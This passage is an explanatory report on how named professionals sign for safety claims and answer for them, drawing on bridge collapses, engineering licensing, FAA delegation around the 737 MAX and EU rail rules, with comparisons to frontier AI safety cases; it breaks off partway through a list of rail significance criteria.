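# Personal sign-off and professional liability for safety claims, from engineering to frontier AI

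## What does it mean to sign for safety?

In a sign-off, a named person formally endorses a claim that something is safe, so that others may rely on it. Engineers sign for bridges, and people in comparable roles sign for aircraft parts, railway changes and clinical software. If the claim was careless or false, the signatory can lose money or a licence, or even go to prison. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now make safety claims too, which raises the question of whether named individuals should answer for those claims in the same way.

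A safety claim is a statement that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, or a narrower statement that this conclusion depends on. "This footbridge can carry a full crowd" is a safety claim. So is "the concrete has reached its design strength", because a bridge of weak concrete could not carry the crowd.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a footbridge, the objective might be a very low chance of collapse. The argument would be that every member and joint is stronger than its load requires, and the evidence would include calculations and concrete tests. The scope might be "pedestrians only, once the bridge is complete", which would exclude the construction period. Readers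 start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the author has to convince them otherwise.

Safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI. Buhl and colleagues write that the method spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. They also report that most practitioners think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence either way and critics see a risk of false assurance. Many signatories never see a full safety case; a bridge engineer, for example, may sign a two-page certificate.

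Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a judgement, whether or not the law attaches a penalty. Liability is legal exposure to damages, fines, loss of a licence or criminal punishment. An engineer who must explain to investigators why she approved a joint is accountable even if no court orders her to pay anything, and a firm can pay damages without anyone in it explaining the decision.

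### The author, the assessor and the decision-maker

Buhl and colleagues describe a usual sequence in which a developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker uses it to decide whether to go ahead. People at each stage may sign, but what they vouch for depends on the stage.

The collapse of a footbridge in Miami is a useful example because the investigators documented who did what. On 15 March 2018, a 950-ton span under construction at Florida International University fell onto a road with traffic on it, killing six people and injuring ten. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (the US agency that investigates transport accidents), gives the probable cause as errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers. FIGG had miscalculated the load and capacity of the joint where two truss members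 met the deck.

The author vouches for the work. In Miami the author was FIGG, whose licensed engineers signed and checked the final design calculations. One of them, the "engineer of record", was in responsible charge of the design, meaning he had to control and supervise the work himself before sealing it.

The independent assessor vouches for an argument someone else made, after checking whether its reasoning and evidence hold up. In Miami, the assessor was Louis Berger. A project summary from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) puts the word "independent" in quotation marks because FIGG hired the firm to review FIGG's own design. The full NTSB report adds that Louis Berger cut its fee to $61,000 and its timetable from ten weeks to seven to win the work and meet FIGG's requirements.

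The decision-maker accepts the remaining risk and has the power to let people walk over the bridge or drive under it, or to refuse. In Miami it is hard to say who that was. The Florida Department of Transportation could close the road, but it had no inspector on site and no duty to keep one there. The inspection firm, Bolton, Perez, had the same authority on paper as the department's own resident engineer, but it had to act together with the department and the university. FIGG and the contractor, MCM, had both requested lane closures before. The NTSB faulted all five organisations for failing to stop work and close the road as the cracks grew.

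British highway authorities separate the roles more clearly. National Highways' *CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures* (2025, since superseded) sorts structures into four categories. Another engineer from the design team may check the simplest structures. For the most demanding, the check team must come from a separate organisation, which the designer proposes and the approving authority agrees. The designer and checker build their own analytical models and may not exchange calculation sheets. The approving authority then signs too. When it agrees the basis of the design, it does not review calculations or detailed drawings, and relies on the other signatures for those. Its approval does not relieve the designer or the checker of any responsibility.

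These certificates also carry two signatures from each firm, one from the team leader and one from a "principal", a senior person with authority to sign for the organisation. A reader can therefore see which engineer led the work and which firm vouches for it.

In smaller systems one party may fill two roles. A regulator, for instance, sometimes both reviews a safety case and decides on it.

### Fact, opinion and decision

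The wording above a signature matters as much as the signatory's role. A signatory may assert a fact, give a professional opinion or record a decision. The examples below are invented wordings for an ordinary footbridge.

| Kind of statement | Wording | What would make the signature false or improper |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "We loaded the span with 40 tonnes for 24 hours on 3 May and measured a sag of 12 mm." | The test did not happen as described, or the figures are wrong. |
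| Opinion | "In my opinion the test and the calculations support the claim that the span can carry a full crowd, assuming that the concrete has reached its design strength." | The signatory did not believe it, or had no reasonable basis for believing it. |
| Decision | "I accept the remaining risk and authorise opening on 1 June." | The signatory lacked the authority, ignored what was known, or accepted more risk than the rules allow. |

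If the bridge opens and later collapses because of a flaw in the steel that no competent engineer would have found, the factual statement is still true. The opinion was mistaken, but the engineer held it honestly and with good reason. The collapse does not make the decision improper. If instead the bridge stands for a century but nobody ever ran the load test, the factual statement was false when the engineer signed it, even though no one was harmed.

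Real certificates mix these kinds, and small differences in wording change how much risk the signer takes on. On the main British form, designers and checkers certify that they have used "reasonable professional skill and care" in trying to ensure that the structure meets the agreed criteria. Bristol City Council's *Design and Check Certificate* uses the same phrase. Such a statement is about how people worked, so a collapse does not by itself disprove it. On the National Highways form for lighting columns and similar minor structures, the signatories certify that the design "fully complies" with named standards, so one non-compliant detail makes the statement false, however careful the designer was.

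Signatories of the form for certain temporary works (structures needed only during construction) certify that "in our opinion" the proposals are satisfactory, and they accept responsibility only towards the organisation procuring the works. That undertaking does not extend to a driver passing underneath, though the law might impose duties beyond those accepted in the form.

Some legislatures have defined what it means to "certify" something. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 6735.5*, a registered engineer's certification is a professional opinion, not a warranty or guarantee. The parallel rule for architects, *section 5536.26* of the same code, leaves the ordinary standard of care unchanged, so an architect cannot defend a careless opinion merely by pointing out that it was an opinion.

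The assessor of the Miami bridge, an engineer at Louis Berger, signed and sealed letters certifying that an independent review had verified the plans, that all review comments had been adequately resolved, and that the plans complied with state and federal requirements. The letters combined a fact, that a review had taken place, with a claim of compliance, which is largely a matter of professional judgement. After the collapse he told investigators that he had modelled the bridge as one finished structure. He regarded the construction stages as outside his scope, and he had suggested analysing the joints but said that the time and budget for this had not been agreed with FIGG. The requirements he certified against included checks of the construction stages, and the span failed at a joint during construction. If he had written "I modelled the completed bridge and did not analyse the joints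 or the construction stages", the statement would have been true, and the university could have seen what he had left out.

People also rely on assurances that nobody has formally signed. Days before the collapse, cracks at the joint were more than 40 times wider than engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete. On the morning of 13 March, FIGG's design manager emailed MCM: "We do not see this as a safety issue." By that evening, FIGG was said to have "confirmed that this is not a safety issue", and the next day MCM passed this on as settled to the firm that would re-tension the steel rods inside the cracked member. The engineer of record did not consider the re-tensioning a design change, so no independent reviewer looked at it before the work was done, and the span fell immediately afterwards.

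Two sets of minutes survive from a meeting held that same morning. The inspector's set, by Bolton, Perez, records that FIGG assured those present that there was no concern about the span's safety. FIGG's set records only that no one expressed concern, so in that version nobody vouched for the bridge.

### How a signature can cost its owner

There are five main routes by which a signatory, or the firm behind the signature, can pay for a bad safety claim:

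- Contract: a client sues because the work or the statement fell short of what the signatory or the firm had promised.
- Negligence: a person to whom the signatory owed a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable care towards them) claims compensation for loss that incompetent or careless work caused, subject to legal tests that differ between countries.
- Professional discipline: a licensing board reprimands, fines, suspends or strikes off the signatory.
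- Regulatory penalty: a government agency fines the signatory or the firm, or bars them from a class of work.
- Criminal law: the state prosecutes, for example over a deliberate lie or a death caused by gross carelessness, and a court may impose a fine or prison.

One event can open several of these routes, and not all of them reach the individual. After the Miami bridge collapse, the U.S. Department of Labor (2018) cited five companies for safety violations and proposed penalties totalling $86,658. *Judge Rejects FIGG's Motion to Halt 10-Year Debarment*, in the trade magazine ENR, reports that the federal highway agency suspended both FIGG and its engineer in charge from federally funded projects and proposed to bar them for ten years. Professional discipline can apply to an engineer alone. In an unrelated case, the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Final Order Adopting Settlement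 Stipulation* (2026) identifies a single engineer as the respondent, by name and licence number.

BTW Media points out in an article on the collapse that the NTSB's accident findings do not determine criminal guilt, contractual damages, professional discipline or the value of a civil claim. Each of those needs its own process, with its own standard of proof.

Professional indemnity insurance, usually called "professional liability" or "errors and omissions" insurance in the United States, pays claims that arise from a professional's negligent work, up to a limit and with exclusions. A firm typically buys one policy for all its staff, and the insurer often pays for lawyers as well as damages. If the limit is $2 million and a court awards $5 million, the firm must pay the other $3 million. Most policies cover claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the engineer did the work, so an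 engineer may need cover for years after retiring.

Insurers commonly refuse to cover dishonesty, criminal fines, and promises that go beyond reasonable skill and care. An engineer who guarantees that a bridge will never fail may therefore have no insurance for that promise, which is one reason professionals prefer to certify that they took care or to state an opinion. Insurance also cannot reverse a prison sentence or the loss of a licence.

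### Frontier models and expert judgement

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models available, though statutes set their own thresholds. Arguments that such a model is safe rely heavily on expert judgement because developers have much less to calculate from than bridge designers do. A US bridge designer multiplies the expected load by a statistically based factor, reduces the expected strength by another, and checks that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load. Developers have no comparable factors for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people as unacceptable. That threshold is equivalent to one such event in ten million years, which is too rare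 to measure by testing. The developer in their sketch argues instead that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. Experts help to decide which capabilities would be dangerous, outside testers try to get the model to show them, and analysts estimate how much later improvements could add. If the experts misjudge which capabilities are dangerous, the model can be unsafe even when every test result is accurate.

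## How does a professional engineer's seal work?

In the United States, a professional engineer's seal is a mark showing the engineer's name, licence number and state. An engineer who seals a design takes personal responsibility for the work, and a state board can revoke the licence of an engineer who seals carelessly. Each state has its own licensing law, but the state boards cooperate through the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the examinations and publishes a template law for legislatures to adapt.

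### From degree to licence

Under NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), an applicant needs an engineering degree, normally from an accredited programme, and must pass two national examinations, Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) and Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE). The applicant also needs five references and four years of increasingly responsible engineering experience. A master's degree reduces the experience requirement to three years, and a doctorate can reduce it to two. States depart from this model, with Washington, for example, requiring at least eight years of experience, according to the Washington State Legislature.

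Many people take this route. NCEES (2026) counted 50,515 FE examinations and 25,990 PE examinations in the first three quarters of its 2025–26 fiscal year.

The state board issues the licence. Under the template, the governor appoints the board's members, who include licensed engineers and members of the public who have never held a licence. Fees fund the board, so it does not depend on the state's general budget. Only licence holders may practise engineering or use the title, unless an exemption applies. The broad definition of engineering covers the design of "buildings, structures, products, machines, processes, and systems" that could affect public health or safety.

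A firm that offers engineering services needs its own certificate and must name a licensed engineer as its managing agent. The firm and the individual engineer each remain responsible, regardless of the other's credentials.

### Responsible charge

Engineers may seal only work that they prepared themselves or had in responsible charge, which the template defines as "direct control and personal supervision". The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires the engineer to have the authority to change, reject or approve the work, to use that authority throughout the design and not only at the end, and to know the project's scope and limitations personally. The Alabama Administrative Code also requires the engineer to have made the decisions on technical policy and design. An engineer who first sees the drawings on the day they need a seal has met none of these conditions,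 even if the drawings are faultless.

An engineer can supervise work without employing the people who do it or sitting beside them. In 2024 North Carolina's board removed the word "employee" from its rule (NCBELS, 2024), but an engineer there may still seal only work done under their direct control and personal supervision.

In Missouri, an engineer who takes over a design that someone else began must redo all the professional work, including the calculations and the research into building codes, and bears the burden of proving it. Under *Mo. Code Regs. tit. 20 § 2030-13.010*, only non-professional tasks such as drafting do not have to be redone. In Alaska, the engineer in responsible charge may authorise colleagues registered in the same discipline to seal drawings for the firm, but remains responsible for the work, according to the trade magazine C+S Engineer.

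Anyone may complain to the board about an engineer. Under the template, the complaint must be in writing, and an engineer who faces a formal hearing gets at least 30 days' notice and may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. If a majority of the board upholds the charges, it can reprimand or fine the engineer, or suspend or revoke the licence. The grounds for discipline include negligence, incompetence, knowingly signing a false statement, working outside one's areas of competence, and sealing work done outside one's responsible charge. The engineer can appeal to a court.

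### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, which had been open for about a year. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) lists 113 dead and 186 injured. The later court judgment gives 114 deaths.

The walkways crossed the atrium at the second and fourth floors, one directly above the other. Steel rods hung from the roof and supported the hollow steel box beams that ran across the underside of each walkway. In the original design, each rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. A nut and washer under each beam transferred that walkway's weight to the rod.

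Havens Steel, which was fabricating the steelwork, ran into problems and proposed two sets of shorter rods instead. One set would hang the fourth-floor walkway's beams from the roof. The other would hang the second-floor walkway's beams from the fourth-floor beams, rather than directly from the roof.

The Bureau's design loads, which combine the estimated weight of the structure with the crowd load required by the building code, show the effect of using separate rods. On the second floor, the two spans that met at the most heavily loaded box beam had design loads of 40,400 and 40,800 pounds. The beam carried half of each, or 40,600 pounds in total, and passed it to a rod at each end, so each connection carried 20,300 pounds. The fourth-floor spans above had design loads of 40,600 and 40,900 pounds, which put about 20,400 pounds on each connection. If the rods had been continuous, each upper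 connection would have carried only that load, but because they were separate, it also had to carry the 20,300 pounds hanging below.

| Part | Load with continuous rods (pounds) | Load with separate rods (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Second-floor connection | 20,300 | 20,300 |
| Fourth-floor connection | 20,400 | 40,700 |
| Rod between the fourth floor and the roof | 40,700 | 40,700 |

The total weight and the pull on the roof stayed the same, but the load on the fourth-floor connection doubled. Someone who checked only the first two figures could have concluded that nothing important had changed.

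The original design was already too weak. The National Bureau of Standards estimated that with continuous rods the connection would have had about 60 percent of the capacity expected under the Kansas City building code. The Bureau found that this was still enough to carry the loads present that evening, so the walkways would probably have survived. With separate rods, they could barely hold their own weight from the start. The investigators estimated that the heaviest load on any fourth-floor connection at the time of the collapse was 21,400 pounds, about half the design load.

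### Who sealed the drawings

The structural engineering firm was G.C.E. International. It had designated its president, Jack Gillum, as the engineer in charge of its Missouri work, and the structural drawings carried his seal. Daniel Duncan, an employee under Gillum's direct supervision, was the project engineer and did the detailed work. Both were licensed in Missouri.

The best account of what they did is Smith (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals opinion on the appeal against their punishment, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*. Judge Smith describes several occasions when somebody could have caught the error.

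Duncan said he had meant the fabricator to design the connections. Structural engineers commonly left that work to fabricators and signalled it by how they drew the connection. But Duncan's drawings appeared to show connections that the engineer had already designed, and they left out load figures a fabricator would have needed. Havens therefore assumed that G.C.E. had designed the connections, including the one that failed, and prepared its own detailed "shop drawings" on that basis.

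When Havens proposed the separate rods, an architect asked Duncan whether the arrangement was structurally sound. Duncan said it was, though he had not done the calculations needed to know. The shop drawings then came back to G.C.E. for approval, and a technician there asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan replied that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept." G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of such connections, but nobody made one before Duncan and Gillum approved the drawings.

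Another chance came when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction. Poor workmanship had caused that accident, but the owner and architect paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum told the owner's representative that he would personally look at every connection in the hotel. G.C.E.'s engineers checked only the roof steel, but the firm reported that "we then checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory."

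### Could the sealing engineer rely on others?

Missouri's licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984. A state commission heard evidence for 27 days and, in a 442-page decision, found grounds to discipline both men and the firm. The board revoked all three certificates, and the Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in 1988, more than six years after the collapse.

The main question was whether Gillum was responsible for a connection that he had not drawn and believed the fabricator was designing. He testified that he could not accept responsibility for the work of engineers at Havens because he had no authority over them. His argument had some merit, since responsible charge rests on the same idea, that engineers should vouch only for work they control.

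The court rejected the argument because of how Missouri's statute defined the effect of a seal. Under the version then in force, an engineer who sealed any plan for a project became responsible for "the whole ... engineering project". The engineer could avoid this only by attaching a signed and sealed statement that identified the documents covered and disclaimed responsibility for the rest, which Gillum had not done. G.C.E. had also contracted to provide all the structural engineering services, and the architect and owner never heard that anyone else would provide them. The firm also had some power over Havens's work, since its contract required it to review the shop drawings and it could have sent them back.

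Gillum and Duncan also argued that they had followed professional custom, since fabricators often designed connections. Smith held that custom could not override the statute. If structural engineers had good reason to rely on a fabricator's design, the legislature could change the law to permit it. Until then the duty was non-delegable, meaning that an engineer could give the task to someone else but still had to answer for the result.

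This is why Gillum also had to answer for Duncan's mistakes. Gillum cited earlier cases in which courts had refused to punish estate agents for their staff's faults. The court replied that licence discipline exists to protect the public, and that Missouri had deliberately placed responsibility on "a known and identified certificated engineer". The commission had also found Gillum himself grossly negligent, partly because he sealed a key drawing without reviewing it or making sure someone else had.

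Missouri required more than ordinary carelessness before it would discipline an engineer. The commission defined gross negligence as conduct that shows "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". The court accepted that definition and added that the level of care required rises with the danger. The walkways weighed about 35 tons each and hung over where hotel guests gathered, and the failure of one connection could bring a whole walkway down. An oversight that might be mere inattention on a garden shed could therefore count as indifference here. The template law sets a lower threshold, allowing a board that uses it to discipline an engineer for "any negligence".

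Duncan and Gillum also objected that one of the drawing errors, the wrong grade of steel for the rods, had not caused the collapse, since the rods did not break. The court answered that causation matters when someone sues for damages but not when a board disciplines an engineer. The breach was complete, at the latest, when their design went into the building with their approval, so the board could have acted even if the walkways had never fallen. But Missouri's board filed its complaint two and a half years after the deaths.

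The court agreed with the engineers on one point and reversed the commission's finding that Gillum was guilty of misconduct over the false report on the atrium. It did so because the board had never charged him with that misconduct, but the reversal did not affect his licence.

The seal in *Duncan* worked as its designers intended. The public could identify one responsible person, and he could not avoid liability by blaming a subcontractor. But the seal did not prevent the accident. It was on the structural drawings throughout, and anyone who took it as evidence that Gillum had checked them was mistaken. States still allow engineers to narrow what a seal covers. In Colorado, for example, an engineer who seals a document is responsible for all of it unless the seal names particular disciplines, such as structural or electrical work, according to the text of the rule on Justia. A narrow seal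 shows more accurately what the engineer reviewed, provided that someone else takes responsibility for the rest.

### Why most products carry no seal

Many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing. The Missouri statute quoted in *Duncan* exempted any full-time employee of a manufacturer whose engineering related to making, selling or installing the employer's products. They could design a machine without a licence, and no licensed engineer had to supervise or seal the design. Most engineered things people use every day, such as cars and kitchen appliances, are manufactured products of this kind.

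The usual argument for the exemption is that a manufacturer can test a product to failure and correct the design before selling thousands of copies, and that the company remains liable if the product injures someone. A building is normally one of a kind and cannot be tested to failure first, so the law requires a named engineer to vouch for the calculations. The weakness of the exemption is that no individual is answerable to a licensing board. If a manager overrules an unlicensed engineer on a safety question, the engineer cannot reply that approving the design would put a licence at risk.

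The exemption also makes it awkward to divide responsibility between engineers and exempt workers, as it did for the Hyatt connection. Judge Smith thought the exemption would cover the people at a steel fabricator who designed connections, whether or not they were engineers. If Gillum could have passed his responsibility to them, it would have moved from someone the board could discipline to people it could not. The court considered it "inconceivable" that the legislature had intended this.

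NCEES does not recommend a manufacturers' exemption. Its template exempts members of other recognised professions, applicants with temporary licences, and people working under a licensed engineer who checks their work. A company that does engineering only for itself does not need a firm's certificate, but its engineers get no matching exemption. A legislature that adopted the template unchanged would therefore bring most product design under the licensing system.

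### Why the seal barely reached software

A program that controls a braking system or a radiation machine can kill people, just as a weak steel connection can. The template's definition of engineering, read literally, would include designing such a program, since it is a "system". For a few years, software engineers could also take their own licensing exam.

Ten state boards wrote letters supporting a new professional engineer (P.E.) exam in software engineering, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) developed the exam with the Texas licensing board and two electrical and computing bodies, IEEE-USA and the IEEE Computer Society, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Candidates first took it in 2013.

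By 2018 NCEES had offered the examination five times, to a total of 81 candidates, or about 16 per sitting. Only 19 people registered for April 2018. Under its rules, NCEES reviews any examination that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it decided to withdraw this one after April 2019.

The numbers were more likely low because programmers had no use for a licence than because they found the examination too hard or objected to being licensed. A structural engineer needs a licence because officials reject unsealed work. Under the template law, for instance, a public body may not carry out an engineering project unless a professional engineer is in responsible charge of it. Hardly any customer or official refuses to install a program because it lacks a seal. Because of the exemption, programmers who worked for manufacturers often had no legal need for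 a licence either. For most programmers, getting a licence would have required years of supervised experience and exposed them to new penalties, with little benefit.

Another legal obstacle is that courts have no agreed standard of practice against which to judge a programmer's work. The law professor Bryan Choi has examined this problem in a series of articles on software and malpractice, including *Software as a Profession* (2020). Malpractice is professional negligence, so a court needs to know what a competent colleague would have done. In medicine, other doctors can testify about accepted treatment, but there is much less agreement among programmers. Competent developers differ over how much testing is enough, which methods to use and which known bugs a company may leave in a product it releases.

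Choi does not conclude that programmers should be free of liability, since malpractice law already deals with fields in which experts disagree. A doctor is not negligent merely because other doctors prefer a different respected treatment, but can be negligent for using one that no competent colleague would defend. Courts could likewise accept a range of software development methods and hold developers liable for work that falls below all of them. This would still require enough agreement among experts to identify the minimum acceptable standard.

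One reply is that licensing can help create the missing standard. Writing a licensing examination requires deciding what a competent practitioner must know, and NCEES began work on the software examination with a "professional activities and knowledge study" for this purpose. A board that disciplines people must then explain in each case which conduct was unacceptable, and later practitioners can read its decisions. The law can even impose a duty that the profession has not accepted. Many structural engineers in the 1970s thought it normal to leave connections to the fabricator, but the *Duncan* court still held them to the statute.

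Missouri's licensing law settled who was responsible for the Hyatt Regency walkways, and the building code set the load that a connection had to carry. Because the code and the statute were so clear, the court said that it did not need expert testimony about acceptable engineering practice. If Missouri had licensed programmers in the same way, it could have named the person responsible for a fatal program, but it would have had no comparable figure for how reliable the program should have been. Developers of frontier AI face a similar gap. They could develop such requirements over time, as could a licensing board for programmers. The board would need far more candidates than the 81 who took the software engineering licensing exam, and probably a rule requiring somebody to ask for their seals.

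## How do aviation designees, rail assessors and clinical safety officers sign?

Engineers seal documents under a personal licence, which they keep from one job to the next. Signatories in aviation, rail and health software depend more on institutions. The US aviation regulator delegates its authority to private engineers, many of whom work for the manufacturer whose designs they examine. In European rail, an independent body reports on a change, but the company making the change declares that the risks are under control. In England, a registered clinician approves the safety case for software used in patient care.

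### Private engineers who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft design only after someone has found that it meets the airworthiness standards. A large design involves more calculations and tests than the agency's own engineers could examine, so section 44702(d) of title 49 of the US Code allows the FAA to delegate examination, testing, inspection and the issuing of certificates to "a qualified private person". Anyone who holds such a delegation is a designee. A designee who examines engineering data is usually a designated engineering representative (DER).

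The FAA appoints each DER individually and sets the limits of their authority in a letter of appointment. The limits can be narrow. According to charts in the FAA's handbook, DERs who specialise in acoustics may only recommend approval of noise test plans and final noise reports. The FAA does not pay its DERs. A company DER draws a salary from the manufacturer whose data they examine, while a consultant DER charges fees to clients.

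Suppose the owner of a business jet wants a satellite antenna on the roof. The installer has to cut holes in the skin, and its engineers calculate that a reinforcing plate will restore the strength of the fuselage. A designated engineering representative (DER) for structures checks the drawings and calculations against the relevant airworthiness rules and signs Form 8110-3. According to the FAA's guide to the form, the DER is assuring the agency that they have reviewed the listed data and verified that it complies. The DER also either approves the data on the FAA's behalf or recommends that the FAA approve it. An older edition of the form, the FAA's *Statement of Compliance With The Federal Aviation Regulations*, states that the data "have been examined in accordance with established procedures and found to comply".

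Once the DER approves the data, the installer can use it as FAA-approved data without waiting for a government engineer. But the signature alone does not clear the jet to fly with its new antenna. A structures DER's approval does not cover the wiring, and the FAA still decides whether to certify the whole modification.

The current edition of the form has a new title, the FAA's *Determination of Compliance with Airworthiness Standards* (2020), which makes it easier to tell the designee's finding from the company's own statement. Federal regulations require a company applying for a design certificate to show that the design complies and certify that it has met the requirements. The designee then makes a finding for the regulator, and the company stays responsible for its design.

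Under section 44702(d), the FAA may rescind a DER's delegation at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. Under FAA regulations, a company DER's appointment also ends when the DER leaves the employer who recommended them. Anyone affected by a designee's action can ask the FAA to reconsider it, and the agency can also reverse the action on its own initiative. Losing a designation is a milder sanction than losing a licence because the engineer can still practise. But it can end a consultant DER's main source of income without the hearing that a licensing board would have to hold.

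### When the manufacturer chooses the signatories

In 2005 the FAA adopted a rule creating the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it grants to a company instead of a person. The company sets up an internal unit, writes a procedures manual for the FAA to approve, and selects employees, called "unit members", to make findings on the agency's behalf. Boeing, which has held an ODA since 2009, also called them authorised representatives. It had about 1,500 of them in the years around the 737 MAX crashes, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

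Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed a Boeing engineer as a designated engineering representative (DER) and dealt with that engineer directly. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), Boeing selected the engineers, and they usually communicated with the FAA through a unit run by Boeing managers, though an engineer's desk and salary might have stayed the same.

The people who know most about a flight-control computer usually work for the company that builds it, and delegating checks on parts such as seat brackets lets the FAA spend its time on new or dangerous features. But a unit member who refuses to make a finding may delay a programme worth billions of dollars, and the employer that bears the cost of the delay also decides the member's pay and promotion.

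### Pressure on Boeing's unit members

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

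The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had eventually delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing's own unit. In 2019, a panel of international regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had reported signs of undue pressure on the unit members working on the MAX. It linked this to conflicting priorities and recommended that unit members be able to speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

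The longest account of the pressure on Boeing's authorised representatives is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey covered Boeing's representatives generally, so it cannot show how many of those who worked on MCAS felt pressured.

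In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without a command, and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found that several authorised representatives knew of this and that none of them told the FAA. It also reported that in 2015, three years before the first crash, one representative rightly asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but nobody raised the question outside the company.

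Fear of the employer and the narrowness of the job may each explain some of this silence. A unit member is responsible for particular findings of compliance, and a worrying simulator result may fall under someone else's finding or under none. The FAA's forms had a place to record that data complied with a rule, but a representative who thought an assumption behind the rule was wrong had to raise it some other way.

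The inspector general's 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8*, placed more of the blame on structure. It found that the FAA and Boeing had largely followed the established process, but that the FAA's engineers had not properly understood MCAS and Boeing's ODA had not ensured that its members were independent enough. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary had recommended keeping the delegation system. Nobody in these inquiries proposed a workable way for the FAA to do all the checking itself, and the argument has mostly been about who should choose the unit members and how to protect them.

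### The 2020 law and its results

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act left ODA in place but changed several of its terms:

- The FAA must approve each unit member whom a design company selects, so the company no longer has the final choice.
- Companies may not stop unit members from talking to the FAA or asking its advice.
- Supervisors at makers of large airliners break the law if they interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, for example by threats or harassment, and can face civil penalties.
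- The FAA must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that feature, unless the task is routine.

Under the last of these changes, an assumption like Boeing's about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS would now go to the regulator first.

The act also required an expert panel to review ODA at the makers of large airliners. The experts reported in February 2024, a few weeks after a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit by then. The experts thought this had reduced opportunities for interference, but found that managers could still retaliate against unit members through salaries and furlough rankings.

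A later enforcement case suggests that they were right to worry. In September 2025 the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in penalties against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply. The alleged pressure came nearly three years after Congress had banned such interference. The allegation concerns the sign-off of one finished aircraft, not a design, and a single case cannot show how common such pressure is.

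Delegation has nevertheless grown again. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June. That September it also let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency. The FAA had taken that power back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

### Are designees government employees?

When someone seeks damages, US courts have generally held that aviation designees are not government employees. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, but not of its contractors. To tell them apart, courts ask whether the government controls the detailed physical performance of the work. In *Charlima v. United States* (1989), a federal appeals court held that a private inspector whom the FAA had designated to issue airworthiness certificates was not a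 government employee. Another appeals court held the same in *Leone v. United States* (1990) for doctors the FAA designates to examine pilots. The FAA tells designees which standards to apply and can dismiss them, but it does not direct their daily work.

Both rulings concern individual designees and predate ODA. *Lu Junhong v. Boeing* (2015) involved a company. Boeing argued that it had acted under a federal officer because of its delegated powers, so it could move lawsuits over a crash to federal court. The appeals court rejected this argument because Boeing's authority was to certify its own compliance with FAA rules.

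An FAA engineer who negligently approves a calculation is personally immune from a damages claim, because the injured person has to sue the United States instead, but a designated engineering representative (DER) who approves the same calculation under the same statute has no such immunity. Suing the United States for poor oversight of the DER is hard, because the Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about the airline Varig that the government is not liable for how the FAA chooses to allocate its checks. An injured passenger is therefore left mainly with claims against private parties, usually the manufacturer.

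### Rail: one body reports and another declares

A company that changes the European railway system has to follow *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which calls the company the "proposer". The proposer may be a train operator, the manager of the tracks, a manufacturer or a firm in charge of maintenance. The change may be technical, such as new brakes, or may concern how people operate or organise the railway.

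Take a track manager that wants to replace the signals beside a line with displays in the driver's cab. It first decides whether the change affects safety. This one obviously does, so the track manager must judge whether the change is "significant", using expert judgement and six criteria:

- how bad the credible worst case would be if the system failed
- how novel the change is, for the industry or for the company
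- how complex it is
- whether the company could monitor it once it was in use
- whether the company could reverse it
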